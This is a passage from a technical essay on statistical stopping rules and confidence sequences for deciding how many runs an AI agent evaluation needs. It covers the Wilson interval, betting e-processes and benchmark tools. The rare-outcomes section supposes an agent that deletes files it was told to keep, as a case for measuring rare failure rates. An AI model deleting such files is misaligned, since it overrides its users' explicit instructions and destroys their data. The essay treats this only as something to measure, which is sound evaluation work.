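and rearranging gives |x̄ − μ| ≤ |μ| · γ/(1 − γ). Wu and Kawai give the same limit. With γ = 0.10, the error could be up to 11.1 percent of the true mean. To keep it to 10 percent, the evaluator should stop at the stricter threshold γ/(1 + γ), which is 0.0909.

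The approximate numbers of runs for pass/fail results at the 95 percent level are:

| True success rate | Within 0.05 | Within 10 percent of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 246 | 117 |
| 0.50 | 385 | 465 |
| 0.10 | 139 | 4,184 |
| 0.02 | 31 | 22,777 |

Neither rule works very well when successes are rare. At a true rate of 0.02, an absolute margin of 0.05 is too wide to be useful, and more than half of all 31-run evaluations would contain no successes. The relative rule requires a very large number of runs, unless the first runs all fail. If they do, the mean and the half-width are both zero, which satisfies the rule, and the evaluator stops immediately with an estimate of zero.

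The number of runs the relative rule requires also depends on whether the evaluator measures successes or failures. Measuring the 0.80 agent's success rate to within 10 percent takes 117 runs, while measuring its failure rate of 0.20 to the same relative precision takes 1,860. A company worried about the cost of failures would need the 1,860 runs.

With profits and losses, the mean can be close to zero, so the half-width has to be smaller than a tenth of a very small number. If the true mean is exactly zero, no number of runs is enough for the intended precision. Wu and Kawai also warn that the rule may stop too early if the estimated mean happens to be large compared with the estimated variance. For success rates, which already have a natural scale, an absolute target is usually better.

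### The replication-count algorithm

A half-width can fall below its target by chance and rise again a few runs later. Hoad, Robinson and Davies (2010), in *Automated selection of the number of replications for a discrete-event simulation*, designed an algorithm that looks ahead before accepting an answer. They had non-specialists in mind, who often use simulation software without knowing how many runs to make. As sim-tools' *Automating the selection of the number of replications* implements it, the procedure is roughly this:

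1. Make a few runs and compute the half-width as a percentage of the mean.
2. Add runs until the percentage meets the target. Record that number of runs as the candidate answer.
3. Make further runs, checking the percentage each time. The look-ahead is five runs for a candidate of up to 100, and 5 percent of the candidate, rounded down, above that.
4. If the target holds throughout, accept the candidate. If it fails at any point, discard the candidate and return to step 2.

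For a candidate of 246 runs, the look-ahead would be 12 more runs. In the treatment centre model, the algorithm gave 145 runs for the triage wait, the same as the simple method. For the registration wait it gave 16, compared with 9 from the simple method, probably because the half-width rose back above the limit soon after the ninth run.

Five extra runs give little protection with pass/fail results. If checking starts after the third run, the agent with a 0.80 success rate has a 17 percent chance of succeeding in all its first eight runs. The algorithm would then return three as the number of runs needed and 100 percent as the success rate. An evaluator using it for success rates should start with a much larger batch.

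When an evaluation has several measures, the one that needs the most runs determines the total. At the treatment centre, the proportion of time that the triage staff were busy needed only 4 runs, but all three results together needed 145. If the intervals must all be correct at once with 95 percent probability, each one also needs a higher confidence level. With two measures at 97.5 percent each, the 0.80 agent's success rate takes about 322 runs instead of 246. Wu and Kawai describe a method that needs fewer runs and doesn't divide the error allowance equally. In tests on queueing systems, adding one or two measures lengthened the runs by an average of 31 percent, with a range of 6 to 83 percent.

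### What Glynn and Whitt proved

Chow and Robbins dealt with averages of independent results. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Stochastic Simulations*, extended the same kind of rule to many other estimates, including long-run averages from a single simulation. They proved that coverage approaches the nominal level as the prescribed interval size approaches zero, if two general conditions hold.

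One requirement is a functional central limit theorem. The ordinary central limit theorem states that the mean's error is approximately normal after a fixed, large number of runs. Under a stopping rule, the data determine the number of runs, so the proof needs a statement about the entire history of the mean. If the evaluator plots the running total of each run's deviation from the true mean, then compresses the plot by a large factor n horizontally and by √n vertically, it should look like Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose successive movements are independent and normally distributed.

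The other requirement is that the variance estimate converge to the true variance with probability one. This means that, for any chosen margin, the estimate would almost surely settle within that margin of the true variance if the runs continued forever. A weaker kind of convergence requires only that the estimate probably be close after any given large number of runs, so it can still occasionally fall far below the true variance. An evaluator who checks after every run would be likely to stop at one of those points, because the confidence interval would look narrow enough.

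Together, these conditions make the stopping point almost predictable when δ is tiny. The evaluator needs so many runs that the variance estimate settles long before the last one, so it hardly matters that the stopping point depends on the data.

The theorem doesn't specify how small δ has to be. At δ = 0.05 the coverage may be below 95 percent, and the theorem doesn't limit how far below. *On the Uniformity of Sequential Procedures* (Carroll, 1977) gives an example in which the standard procedure does not keep its intended coverage uniformly across a set of distributions. So a δ that is small enough for one agent's scores may be too large for another's. Bahadur and Savage (1956), cited by Bayer and colleagues, proved more broadly that no procedure can guarantee a fixed margin of error at a fixed confidence level without prior information about the distribution.

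Evaluators of pass/fail tasks do have prior information, because every result is either 0 or 1. Wu and Kawai describe a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of such results can stray from the true rate. For an error probability α, it requires

n = ln(2/α)/(2δ²), rounded up

At the 95 percent level with δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 738 runs. It holds for every success rate and for this exact δ, but requires three times the 246 runs that the approximate formula gives for an agent with a 0.80 success rate. Asparouhov (2000), in *Sequential fixed width confidence intervals*, developed sequential and two-stage procedures specifically for success probabilities. On average, these procedures need close to the calculated minimum number of runs for a given interval width and confidence level.

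### When the variance is hard to estimate

The variance is easy to estimate from independent runs, but much harder from the dependent observations within one long run. In *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Confidence Interval Construction*, Dong and Glynn (2019) showed how to stop without a consistent estimate of the variance, meaning one that converges to the true value. They used standardized time series, which divides the error of the mean by a measure of how much the data fluctuate during the run. The unknown variance affects both in the same proportion, so it cancels. An older paper, *Two-Stage Stopping Procedures Based on Standardized Time Series*, combines this method with Stein's two stages.

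The ratio has a different distribution if the stopping time depends on the data. Dong and Glynn derived that distribution in the limit as δ approaches zero and used it to find the correct multiplier.

In the 2019 talk, Glynn explained the problem with a simpler setup that would suit an agent meant to run indefinitely. The evaluator starts m runs in parallel, extends them all, and stops when the m averages are close enough together. Because m is fixed, the spread of the averages never becomes a precise estimate of the true variance. With only five runs, the averages will sometimes bunch together by luck, and the evaluator would stop just then. As a result, the usual t multiplier gives the wrong coverage even as δ shrinks to zero.

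Glynn's correction replaces the t multiplier for m runs with the one for m − 2 runs, multiplied by √((m − 1)/(m − 3)). At the 95 percent level, this raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 6.09 for five runs, and from 2.26 to 2.68 for ten. The method requires at least four runs and assumes that they all approach the same long-term average, which an agent's runs may not do.

### Which assumptions agent runs meet

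Fresh-start runs in separate containers are close to independent, and they have the same distribution if each begins with the same prompt and files. Pass/fail results and scores with fixed limits always have a finite variance. Independent, identically distributed results with a finite variance satisfy both of Glynn and Whitt's requirements, so fresh-start runs are among the easiest cases for their theorem. When these conditions fail, it is mostly because of systems that the runs share.

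A cache that returns complete stored replies can make runs dependent. If every run had an exact duplicate, 246 runs would contain only as much information as 123. The formula would still give a half-width of 0.05, but the correct one would be about 0.07. A search tool that stores its results could cause a milder version of this problem, since one poor result would affect every run that uses the same query. Many providers also cache the model's internal calculations for prompts that several requests share, but this is harmless because the model still samples each reply afresh.

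If the provider updates the model partway through, the runs no longer have the same distribution. Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after run 123. The evaluator would get a narrow interval around 0.75, although neither version succeeds at that rate. Comparing the first 123 runs with the next 123 would miss a drop of this size more than half the time. It is safer to request a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, and to record the date of each run. Rules that take weeks to finish are more likely to be affected by an update than Stein's two-stage procedure.

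When parallel runs reach a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer can send per minute, several may time out together. If results within each batch of ten parallel runs have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the overall mean is 1.9 times what the formula for independent runs gives, so a calculated half-width of 0.05 should be 0.069. Deleting the affected runs may introduce a bias instead, because long runs send more requests and are more likely to reach the limit.

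Evaluators who launch runs in parallel should also wait for all of them to finish before checking the half-width. An agent usually stops once it solves the task, while a failing one may continue until its budget runs out, so the first runs to finish are likely to include too many successes.

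## Why the stopped interval misses the truth too often

Even if all runs are independent and the evaluator waits for every one to finish, an interval from a stopping rule usually contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level. The variance estimate and the half-width rise and fall together as results come in. An evaluator who stops as soon as the half-width is small enough is therefore more likely to stop when the variance estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow for the number of runs.

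Suppose an agent's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator wants the mean to within 3 points with 90 percent confidence. If the evaluator knew the standard deviation, 30 runs would be enough. With an estimated one, the evaluator may stop much earlier or somewhat later, and the chance that the mean really is within 3 points depends on when:

| Runs at the stop | Chance that the mean is within 3 points of the truth |
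|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 40 | 94% |

Stopping ten runs early lowers coverage by 8 percentage points, while stopping ten runs late raises it by only 4. So coverage would be below 90 percent even if the evaluator made 30 runs on average.

This example rescales one from Singham and Schruben's *Analysis of Sequential Stopping Rules* (2009), where the rule can stop from the second observation onwards. The distribution of the number of observations at the stop has an extra peak at very low values, because the first few results sometimes happen to be close together. By their formula, about 5 percent of experiments stop after two observations. Halving the target to 1.5 points lowers that to about 3 percent.

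### Calculating the loss of coverage

*Finite-Sample Performance of Absolute Precision Stopping Rules* (Singham and Schruben, 2012) calculates the coverage for independent, normally distributed results. Such results satisfy every assumption behind the t formula, so any shortfall in coverage must come from the stopping rule.

For normal data, the mean of the first k results is independent of all the variance estimates up to that point. Among experiments that stop after k runs, the mean therefore has the same distribution as if the evaluator had chosen k in advance. This gives

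coverage = sum over k of P(|x̄ₖ − μ| ≤ δ) × P(stop after k runs)

The first probability is the one in the table above. The second is harder to calculate, because an experiment can stop after k runs only if it didn't stop earlier. The half-width reaches the target when the variance estimate is at most δ²k/t². For each k, starting from two runs, Singham and Schruben calculated the distribution of the variance estimate among experiments still going, then the probability that the next result would bring it below that limit.

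If δ is very large, the rule stops after two runs, and an interval of ±δ is wide enough to contain the true mean almost every time. As δ shrinks, coverage falls below the nominal level and reaches a minimum. It then rises towards the nominal level but stays below it for any δ an evaluator could use. Reducing δ therefore doesn't fully correct the coverage, even though it requires many more runs.

The cheaper remedy is to keep δ and calculate the half-width at a higher confidence level. For each desired coverage, Singham and Schruben found the level that is high enough for any δ. For normal data, this level hardly depends on the variance, so the evaluator can choose it without knowing the variance.

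| Coverage wanted | Level to use, normal data | Level to use, exponential data | Level to use, correlated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.4% | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 97.6% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To get 95 percent coverage, an evaluator would stop when the half-width of the 97.6 percent confidence interval reaches δ, then report the mean plus or minus δ as a 95 percent interval. This takes about a third more runs, because the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.26. In the table, a rule set at 94.7 percent covers only 90 percent at the least favourable δ, so the coverage of a rule set at 95 percent can fall to just over 90 percent.

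Exponential data have many small values and a few large ones, as the costs of an agent's runs might. In the correlated data, each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Runs that each start fresh shouldn't be correlated like this, but consecutive steps within one run might be. The 99.8 percent level takes about two and a half times as many runs as the usual 95 percent level.

All these levels are for a rule that can stop after two observations. An evaluator who starts with 20 or 30 would probably need a smaller correction.

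### When every run agrees

Pass/fail results make early stopping much worse, because a short series of them can have zero variance. If an evaluator first checks the 0.80 agent after five runs, all five have the same result with probability 0.33, and the rule stops with an interval of zero width. The estimated success rate is then 100 percent, except in about one in a thousand of these cases, where all five runs fail and the estimate is zero. Coverage therefore can't exceed 67 percent, however well the rule works in the other evaluations.

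A larger first batch helps, but less for better agents:

| Runs before the first check | All agree, true rate 0.80 | All agree, true rate 0.95 | All agree, true rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 13% | 67% |

A first batch of 20 runs would be reasonable for the 0.80 agent, but if an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, more than a third of evaluations would stop after that batch and report a perfect score. A higher confidence level would not help, because the estimated standard error is zero when every run succeeds, so the interval has zero width at any confidence level.

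The underlying fault is in the interval. The usual formula for a proportion, called the Wald interval, estimates the variance as p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta, in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its coverage is erratic even when the number of runs is fixed, and that common textbook advice about when it is safe can't be trusted. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

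(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that is within z standard errors of the observed rate p̂. The standard error is calculated from p(1 − p), so it isn't zero when all the runs agree. Ten successes in ten runs give an interval from 0.72 to 1, which is reasonably wide for so few runs.

After n successes and no failures, the Wilson interval has a half-width of z²/(2(n + z²)). At the 95 percent level, this first falls to 0.05 when n is 35, so an evaluator using the interval can't stop before then. The agent with a true success rate of 0.80 has only about one chance in 2,500 of succeeding 35 times in a row. The 0.95 agent does so 17 percent of the time, but the interval then runs from 0.90 to 1 and contains the true rate. Using the Wilson interval barely changes the number of runs needed at an observed rate of 0.80, where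 its half-width reaches 0.05 after about 245 runs, compared with 246 by the ordinary formula.

### An exact guarantee for pass/fail results

The Wilson interval prevents zero-width stops, but it doesn't correct for repeated checks, so its coverage can still be somewhat below 95 percent. For pass/fail results, an evaluator can calculate the coverage of a stopping rule exactly. Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues, in *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion*, did this by counting sequences of results:

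1. List every combination of a successes in n runs at which the rule stops.
2. For each one, count the sequences of results that lead to it without stopping earlier. Call this number H.
3. For a true success rate p, the probability of stopping there is H · pᵃ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵃ.
4. Add up these probabilities wherever a/n is within δ of p. The total is the coverage at p.

The evaluator can repeat this for many values of p and make the rule stricter until the lowest coverage is 95 percent.

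Two rules designed this way pull the estimated rate towards one half when calculating the variance. Frey (2010), whose method Yaacoub and colleagues describe, adds a fixed and equal number of imaginary successes and failures. For 95 percent coverage and a half-width of 0.05, the best number is six of each. Yaacoub and colleagues instead add √n/2 of each, so the number doesn't need tuning for each half-width. Both rules use the imaginary results only to decide when to stop, then report the observed success rate plus or minus δ.

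| Stopping rule, half-width 0.05 | Earliest stop if every run succeeds | Approximate runs for the 0.80 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wald interval | first check | 246 |
| Wilson interval | 35 | 245 |
| Frey | 91 | 274 |
| Yaacoub and colleagues | 79 | 277 |

The guarantee therefore takes 11 to 13 percent more runs than the ordinary formula. The rule from Yaacoub and colleagues also never takes more than 408 runs, whatever the agent's success rate. For an evaluator with pass/fail results and a fixed precision target, the guarantee seems well worth the extra runs.

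### Fewer checks and repeated confirmation

Scores in dollars or points don't allow this exact calculation unless the evaluator knows their distribution, so simpler repairs are still useful. One is to check less often, which gives fewer chances to stop on a variance estimate that happens to be too low. When Singham and Schruben checked normal data after every fifth observation, the nominal confidence level needed for 95 percent coverage fell from 97.6 to 95.8 percent. Using 95.8 percent instead of 95 percent requires about 8 percent more runs, plus up to four more before the next check. Less frequent checking suits agent evaluations well because evaluators often launch runs in parallel batches anyway.

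They also tried stopping only after the half-width had met the target at two checks, not necessarily consecutive. The required confidence level was then 96.3 percent, which takes about 13 percent more runs.

The look-ahead in the replication-count algorithm is stricter because the target must hold at several checks in a row, but it gives little protection when the first few pass/fail results are all the same.

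### Queue simulations that stopped too early

Researchers at the University of Canterbury studied early stopping in simulated queues, using single long runs that each continued until the half-width was a small percentage of the estimated mean. *Some effects of transient deletion on sequential steady-state simulation* (McNickle, Ewing and Pawlikowski, 2009) plots one such run for a server that is busy 90 percent of the time. The run met a 10 percent target twice before the hundredth check, but it needed about 250 checks to reach that precision.

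In *Sequential Steady-State Simulation*, Lee, Pawlikowski and McNickle repeated a simulation of this kind 3,000 times at each of nine loads to see how bad the early results were. They called a run too short if it was more than one standard deviation shorter than average. At 90 percent load, 8.8 percent of runs were too short, and only 38 percent of the intervals from those runs contained the true mean, compared with the nominal 95 percent. At 50 percent load, 70 percent of the intervals from too-short runs contained it.

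Some of this shortfall probably comes from the difficulty of estimating the variance of dependent data. One method in *On Automated Sequential Steady-State Simulation* (Lee, 2000) divides the simulation into independent cycles, each beginning when a customer arrives to find the system empty. This is closer to the situation of an evaluator whose runs each start fresh.

When the first check came after two cycles, 18 percent of 10,000 simulations at 90 percent load stopped within 28 cycles, though the average was about 9,300. Earlier researchers had suggested waiting for at least ten cycles, but Lee still found extremely short runs with that minimum. They disappeared when the minimum was raised to 30 cycles for two kinds of queue and to 100 for a third, whose service times varied more. So the right minimum depends on how variable the results are, which an evaluator may not know at the start.

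Requiring at least 100 cycles made the average simulation of the standard queue at 90 percent load 23 percent longer. Nearly all of that increase must have come from simulations that would have stopped by accident and now continued until they had much more data, because the minimum itself is tiny compared with the average length. Coverage improved but was still below 95 percent.

Lee and colleagues also tried repeating the entire simulation. Keeping only the longest of three runs brought coverage up to about 95 percent in their experiments. Keeping the run with the smallest relative half-width made coverage worse, and more repeats made it worse still, because this choice again favours runs with low variance estimates. Someone who repeats an agent evaluation and publishes the most precise-looking result would make the same mistake.

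Lee found that pooling all three runs was safer than keeping only the longest. Coverage was at least 95 percent in nearly every case, and the intervals were narrower. But three complete evaluations cost about three times as much as one, while raising the confidence level adds about a third to the cost if the results are roughly normal. Tripling the budget is therefore hard to justify for independent agent runs.

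Tight targets did not fully solve the problem in these queues either. With a 5 percent target, McNickle and colleagues measured coverage between 92.7 and 93.9 percent for the standard queue, depending on the load. Coverage was 92.7 percent at 90 percent load, where each simulation used about 654,000 customers on average.

### Rare outcomes

For rare events, an interval can have high coverage and still be too wide to be useful. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent deletes files that it was told to keep. After 35 runs without a deletion, the Wilson half-width is below 0.05 and the evaluation stops, with an interval from zero to almost 10 percent. An agent that deletes such files in 2 percent of runs would complete 35 runs without a deletion about half the time, yet it would delete files in about 200 of 10,000 customer runs.

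When nothing has happened, the upper limit is the useful number. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the data do not rule out at the 95 percent level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. Thirty-five clean runs give an upper limit of about 8 percent, slightly lower than the Wilson limit because this calculation puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on one side. It takes about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 percent and about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000, but no number of clean runs can show that it is zero.

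The evaluator should therefore choose the highest acceptable rate before calculating the number of runs from it. Another option for rare events is a relative margin, which *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) recommends. This can take far more runs than setting an upper limit. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within half its value takes about 15,000 runs, five times as many as showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 when no events occur.

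A compromise is to use a smaller margin only when the estimate is close to 0 or 1. In one example from Yaacoub and colleagues, the evaluator stops at ±0.1 if the estimate is between 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise keeps the existing runs and adds more until the margin is ±0.01. If no events occur, this rule requires about 700 runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.4 percent on the event rate. That may be low enough for a formatting error, but probably not for deleted files.

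Adding runs after seeing the results causes trouble here too. To show that a rate is below 1 percent, an evaluator needs 299 clean runs, or 473 runs in total if one event occurs. If the evaluator plans 299 runs, sees one deletion, and extends to 473 without another, the agent gets two chances to pass. Either number would be correct if fixed in advance, but using both raises the risk of passing an agent that should fail. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 percent has a 5.0 percent chance of passing at 299 runs and a 2.6 percent chance of missing that pass but passing after the extension, so the total risk is 7.6 percent instead of 5. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because they remain valid however often the evaluator looks.

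The 3/n limit also depends on detecting every event. If the automated check for deleted files catches only half of the deletions, the upper limit on the true rate after n runs without an alarm is about 6/n.

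## Intervals that may be checked after every run

An ordinary 95 percent interval recalculated after every run has many chances to miss the true value, and would be certain to miss it at some point if the runs went on forever. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of runs, that all contain the true value with at least 95 percent probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, showed that this guarantee is equivalent to 95 percent coverage under every possible stopping rule. So the evaluator can stop because the interval is narrow enough or the money has run out, and can add more runs later.

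### Betting against a success rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the success rate, the evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every run before seeing its result. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the result X multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(X − m)

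Here λ is the size of the bet, positive for a bet on a pass and negative for a bet on a fail. The evaluator can choose λ based on earlier results, but it must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that wealth never becomes negative.

If m is the true success rate, the game is fair, because the multiplier averages exactly 1 for any λ. An evaluator who bets well against a wrong m should see their wealth grow large. Once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 95 percent confidence sequence, the evaluator excludes m.

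Suppose an agent fails only the fourth of its first eleven runs. The evaluator bets λ = 1 against a success rate of 0.5, so a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a fail by 0.5. Against a rate of 0.8, the evaluator bets λ = 0.5, so the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.6.

| Run | Result | Wealth against 0.5 | Wealth against 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | pass | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 3 | pass | 3.38 | 1.33 |
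| 4 | fail | 1.69 | 0.80 |
| 5 | pass | 2.53 | 0.88 |
| 6 | pass | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| 7 | pass | 5.70 | 1.06 |
| 8 | pass | 8.54 | 1.17 |
| 9 | pass | 12.81 | 1.29 |
| 10 | pass | 19.22 | 1.41 |
| 11 | pass | 28.83 | 1.56 |

The eleventh run excludes 0.5, but 0.8 remains plausible. The evaluator plays a separate game for each candidate value, using the same results, and the interval consists of the values not yet excluded.

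Ville's inequality limits how often this procedure excludes the true rate. In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would have an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit applies to the highest wealth ever reached, so an excluded candidate can stay excluded even if its wealth later falls.

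Bets on passes can only rule out success rates that are too low. To rule out high ones as well, the evaluator can use half of the starting wealth to bet on passes and the other half to bet on fails. In the example, the evaluator would then have to wait until run 12 to rule out a success rate of 0.5, and that run would also have to pass.

Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-process. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and, if the candidate is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. Its value at any one moment is an e-value.

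The betting method doesn't need normally distributed results or a minimum number of runs. It requires known limits on the results, and the expected result of the next run must be the same whatever happened in earlier runs. Runs that start fresh meet the second requirement unless something connects them, such as a cache of stored replies. Poor bets widen the interval but leave it valid.

Howard and colleagues' intervals remain valid even if a provider's update changes the agent's success rate partway through, but they then estimate the average rate over the runs so far.

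### How many more runs it takes

One of the boundaries that Howard and colleagues describe, the normal mixture, averages the wealth over many bet sizes, weighted by a normal distribution. For results between 0 and 1, it gives the half-width directly:

half-width = √((n/4 + ρ) · ln((n/4 + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / n

The term n/4 is the largest variance that the sum of n such results can have. The evaluator chooses ρ in advance, which determines the number of runs at which the interval is most efficient. At the 95 percent level, the best ρ for a given n is about n/33, which reduces the half-width to roughly √(2.3/n). A half-width of 0.05 then requires 922 runs, with ρ equal to 28, compared with 246 runs under the ordinary formula for the 0.80 agent.

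Assuming the worst possible variance would alone raise the number of runs from 246 to 385, and allowing the evaluator to stop at any time raises it to 922. The choice of ρ matters less. An evaluator who tuned the boundary for 100 runs and then continued to a half-width of 0.05 would need about 1,060 runs. Howard and colleagues also give a simpler formula that needs no tuning, but it takes about 1,720 runs, and they recommend it only when a simple formula is essential.

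The normal mixture's half-width depends only on n, so an evaluator who will stop only at ±0.05 knows beforehand that this takes 922 runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 738 runs fixed in advance. The extra 184 runs are worthwhile only if the evaluator might want to stop earlier or continue for longer.

Methods that adapt to the variance can need far fewer runs. If the evaluator could replace the worst-case variance of 0.25 with the agent's true variance of 0.16, the normal mixture formula would give about 590 runs. In practice the evaluator has to learn the variance from the results, as in the betting method.

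One simple betting strategy predicts the chance that the next run passes as (passes so far + 1)/(runs so far + 2). It then multiplies the wealth by the predicted probability of the actual result, divided by the probability that the candidate gives to the same result. This strategy never needs to be told the variance, and it takes approximately these numbers of runs to reach a half-width of 0.05:

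| True success rate | Ordinary formula | Normal mixture | Simple betting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 385 | 922 | 1,260 |
| 0.80 | 246 | 922 | 810 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 922 | 250 |

The simple strategy needs many runs for an agent that passes half of them, but for one that passes 95 percent, it needs about a quarter as many as the normal mixture. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop several better strategies, which choose bets by estimating how quickly each would grow the wealth.

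Adapting to the variance matters even more for scores in dollars. Suppose an agent's final balance can be anywhere from $0 to $50,000, but its standard deviation is only $1,000. A boundary that assumes the worst-case standard deviation, $25,000, needs 625 times as many runs as one that uses the true value. The evaluator must also be certain of the limits, because a single result outside them invalidates the guarantee.

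Researchers have begun to use these methods for agents. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) evaluates agents that play games with hidden information. It treats each hand as an independent observation with a known maximum payoff and stops the evaluation when the half-width of a confidence sequence for the mean payoff shrinks to a target.

In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each proposed up to 50 changes to make a Python library faster. The evaluation timed the code before and after each change on generated test cases. It checked the results after ten pairs of timings and then after every five more, and stopped when either of two e-values reached 100 or after 150 pairs. A threshold of 100 corresponds to an error probability of 1 percent. But each test repeated the timings of a single change, so the results don't show whether another run of the agent would have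 proposed equally good changes.

### Choosing which questions to grade

An evaluator with a large benchmark might reach a narrow interval sooner by choosing the most informative questions. Hsu and Shekhar tested this in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for a new model on a fixed set of 500 questions. They used earlier models' answers to predict which questions the new model would get right and updated the predictions as its results came in.

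They compared two kinds of e-process. One uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much better the predictions explain the results than a candidate average does. The other uses bets like those above. They combined each with several ways of picking questions, including uniform sampling, which gives every question the same chance of selection. The adaptive rules favoured questions that should make the wealth grow fastest or improve the predictions.

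When the true probability of a correct answer was known for every question, the likelihood-ratio version usually needed fewer questions than the betting version. When the probabilities were predicted, the betting version was more robust to prediction errors. The main comparison used five simulated models with average accuracies from 16 to 94 percent, and no selection rule was best on all five. Uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules, and it was competitive on all five models when combined with betting.

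Adaptive selection can backfire because the method has to correct for questions' unequal chances of being selected. A question with a very small chance gets a very large weight if it is selected, so the evaluator must bet cautiously in case it comes up. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, a question's chance could be as low as a twentieth of what it would be under uniform selection. By their formula, this cuts the largest permitted bet on passes against a candidate of 0.8 from 0.56 to 0.05. Smaller bets make the wealth grow more slowly, so wrong candidates take longer to reject.

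These results come from simulated answers, with only 16 evaluations per simulated model in the main comparison. Hsu and Shekhar also tested candidate values on a grid of a few hundred points, and they warn that this shortcut isn't generally valid at the stated confidence level. I would treat them as a reason to try uniform sampling first, not as a ranking of the methods.

*CELEUS*, from June 2026, saved more with a similar approach. It uses the tested model's answer probabilities to estimate how likely each ungraded answer is to be wrong, then compares that estimate with a smaller model's answer. It is more likely to grade a question next if the two conflict. After each grading, it combines the known results with the estimates for the remaining questions and corrects for the error in the estimate it has just checked. This correction makes each new observation right on average, even when the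 estimates are poor.

The baseline was an ordinary betting method with uniform sampling. The table gives the median number of graded answers needed for a full width of 0.05:

| Benchmark | Questions available | Betting baseline | CELEUS without the smaller model | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
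| AG News (topics of news stories) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full CELEUS method needed 54 to 62 percent fewer grades than the baseline. Most of that saving remained when the method used no estimates and picked ungraded questions uniformly, so the saving came mainly from how CELEUS constructs its interval.

CELEUS also kept its coverage in a simulation with a nominal error rate of 5 percent. Its intervals missed the true value 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for an earlier method, Cer-Eval. Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval, which its proof doesn't account for.

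CELEUS would save less for agents, because it reduces the number of answers that someone has to grade, not the number of runs. Its selection rule needs the tested model's output on every question in the pool beforehand. Those outputs take little compute for multiple-choice questions, but an agent's runs are usually the main expense. CELEUS also gives each question one fixed result, so it doesn't account for an agent that passes a task in one run and fails it in another.

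CELEUS also cannot reach its target of ±0.025 on a small benchmark. To cover questions in general, it widens its interval by an amount that depends only on the size of the pool. This adds 0.006 to the half-width with 68,221 questions, but would add 0.066 with 500 tasks, however many of them the evaluator graded. The pool would need at least 3,500 tasks for the method to reach its target.

### A Bayesian rule for many tasks

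A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the first run. Updating the prior with the results gives a posterior distribution, and a 95 percent credible interval contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. If an evaluator considers every success rate equally plausible and then sees eight passes in ten runs, the credible interval is 0.48 to 0.94.

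The software package optstop, which AISI published in August 2026, stops when a credible interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* describes how it works. The evaluator divides the evaluation into groups, typically one for each combination of model and benchmark. Within a group of pass/fail tasks, optstop assumes that the success probability θᵢ of task i follows

ln(θᵢ/(1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

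where μ is the typical level of performance, σ is how much the tasks differ, and zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The logarithm keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The default prior for μ is centred on a success rate of 50 percent and puts about 95 percent of its weight between 5 and 95 percent.

This is a hierarchical model, in which each task's estimate also depends on the results of the other tasks. If an agent passes the only run of a task, the estimate for that task is still below 100%, because the model moves it towards the group's average. This adjustment shrinks as the task gets more runs. The group's score is the average of the estimated θᵢ.

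Each level has its own threshold. Optstop stops repeating a task once the interval for that task is narrow enough, and it ends the whole group, including any tasks it hasn't started, once the interval for the group's score is narrow enough. By default it uses 97 percent intervals and a full width of 0.05, which is strict for a single task. The 0.80 agent would need about 1,200 runs, and even an agent that never failed would need nearly 60. In a benchmark with ten runs per task, most of the saving must therefore come from the group threshold.

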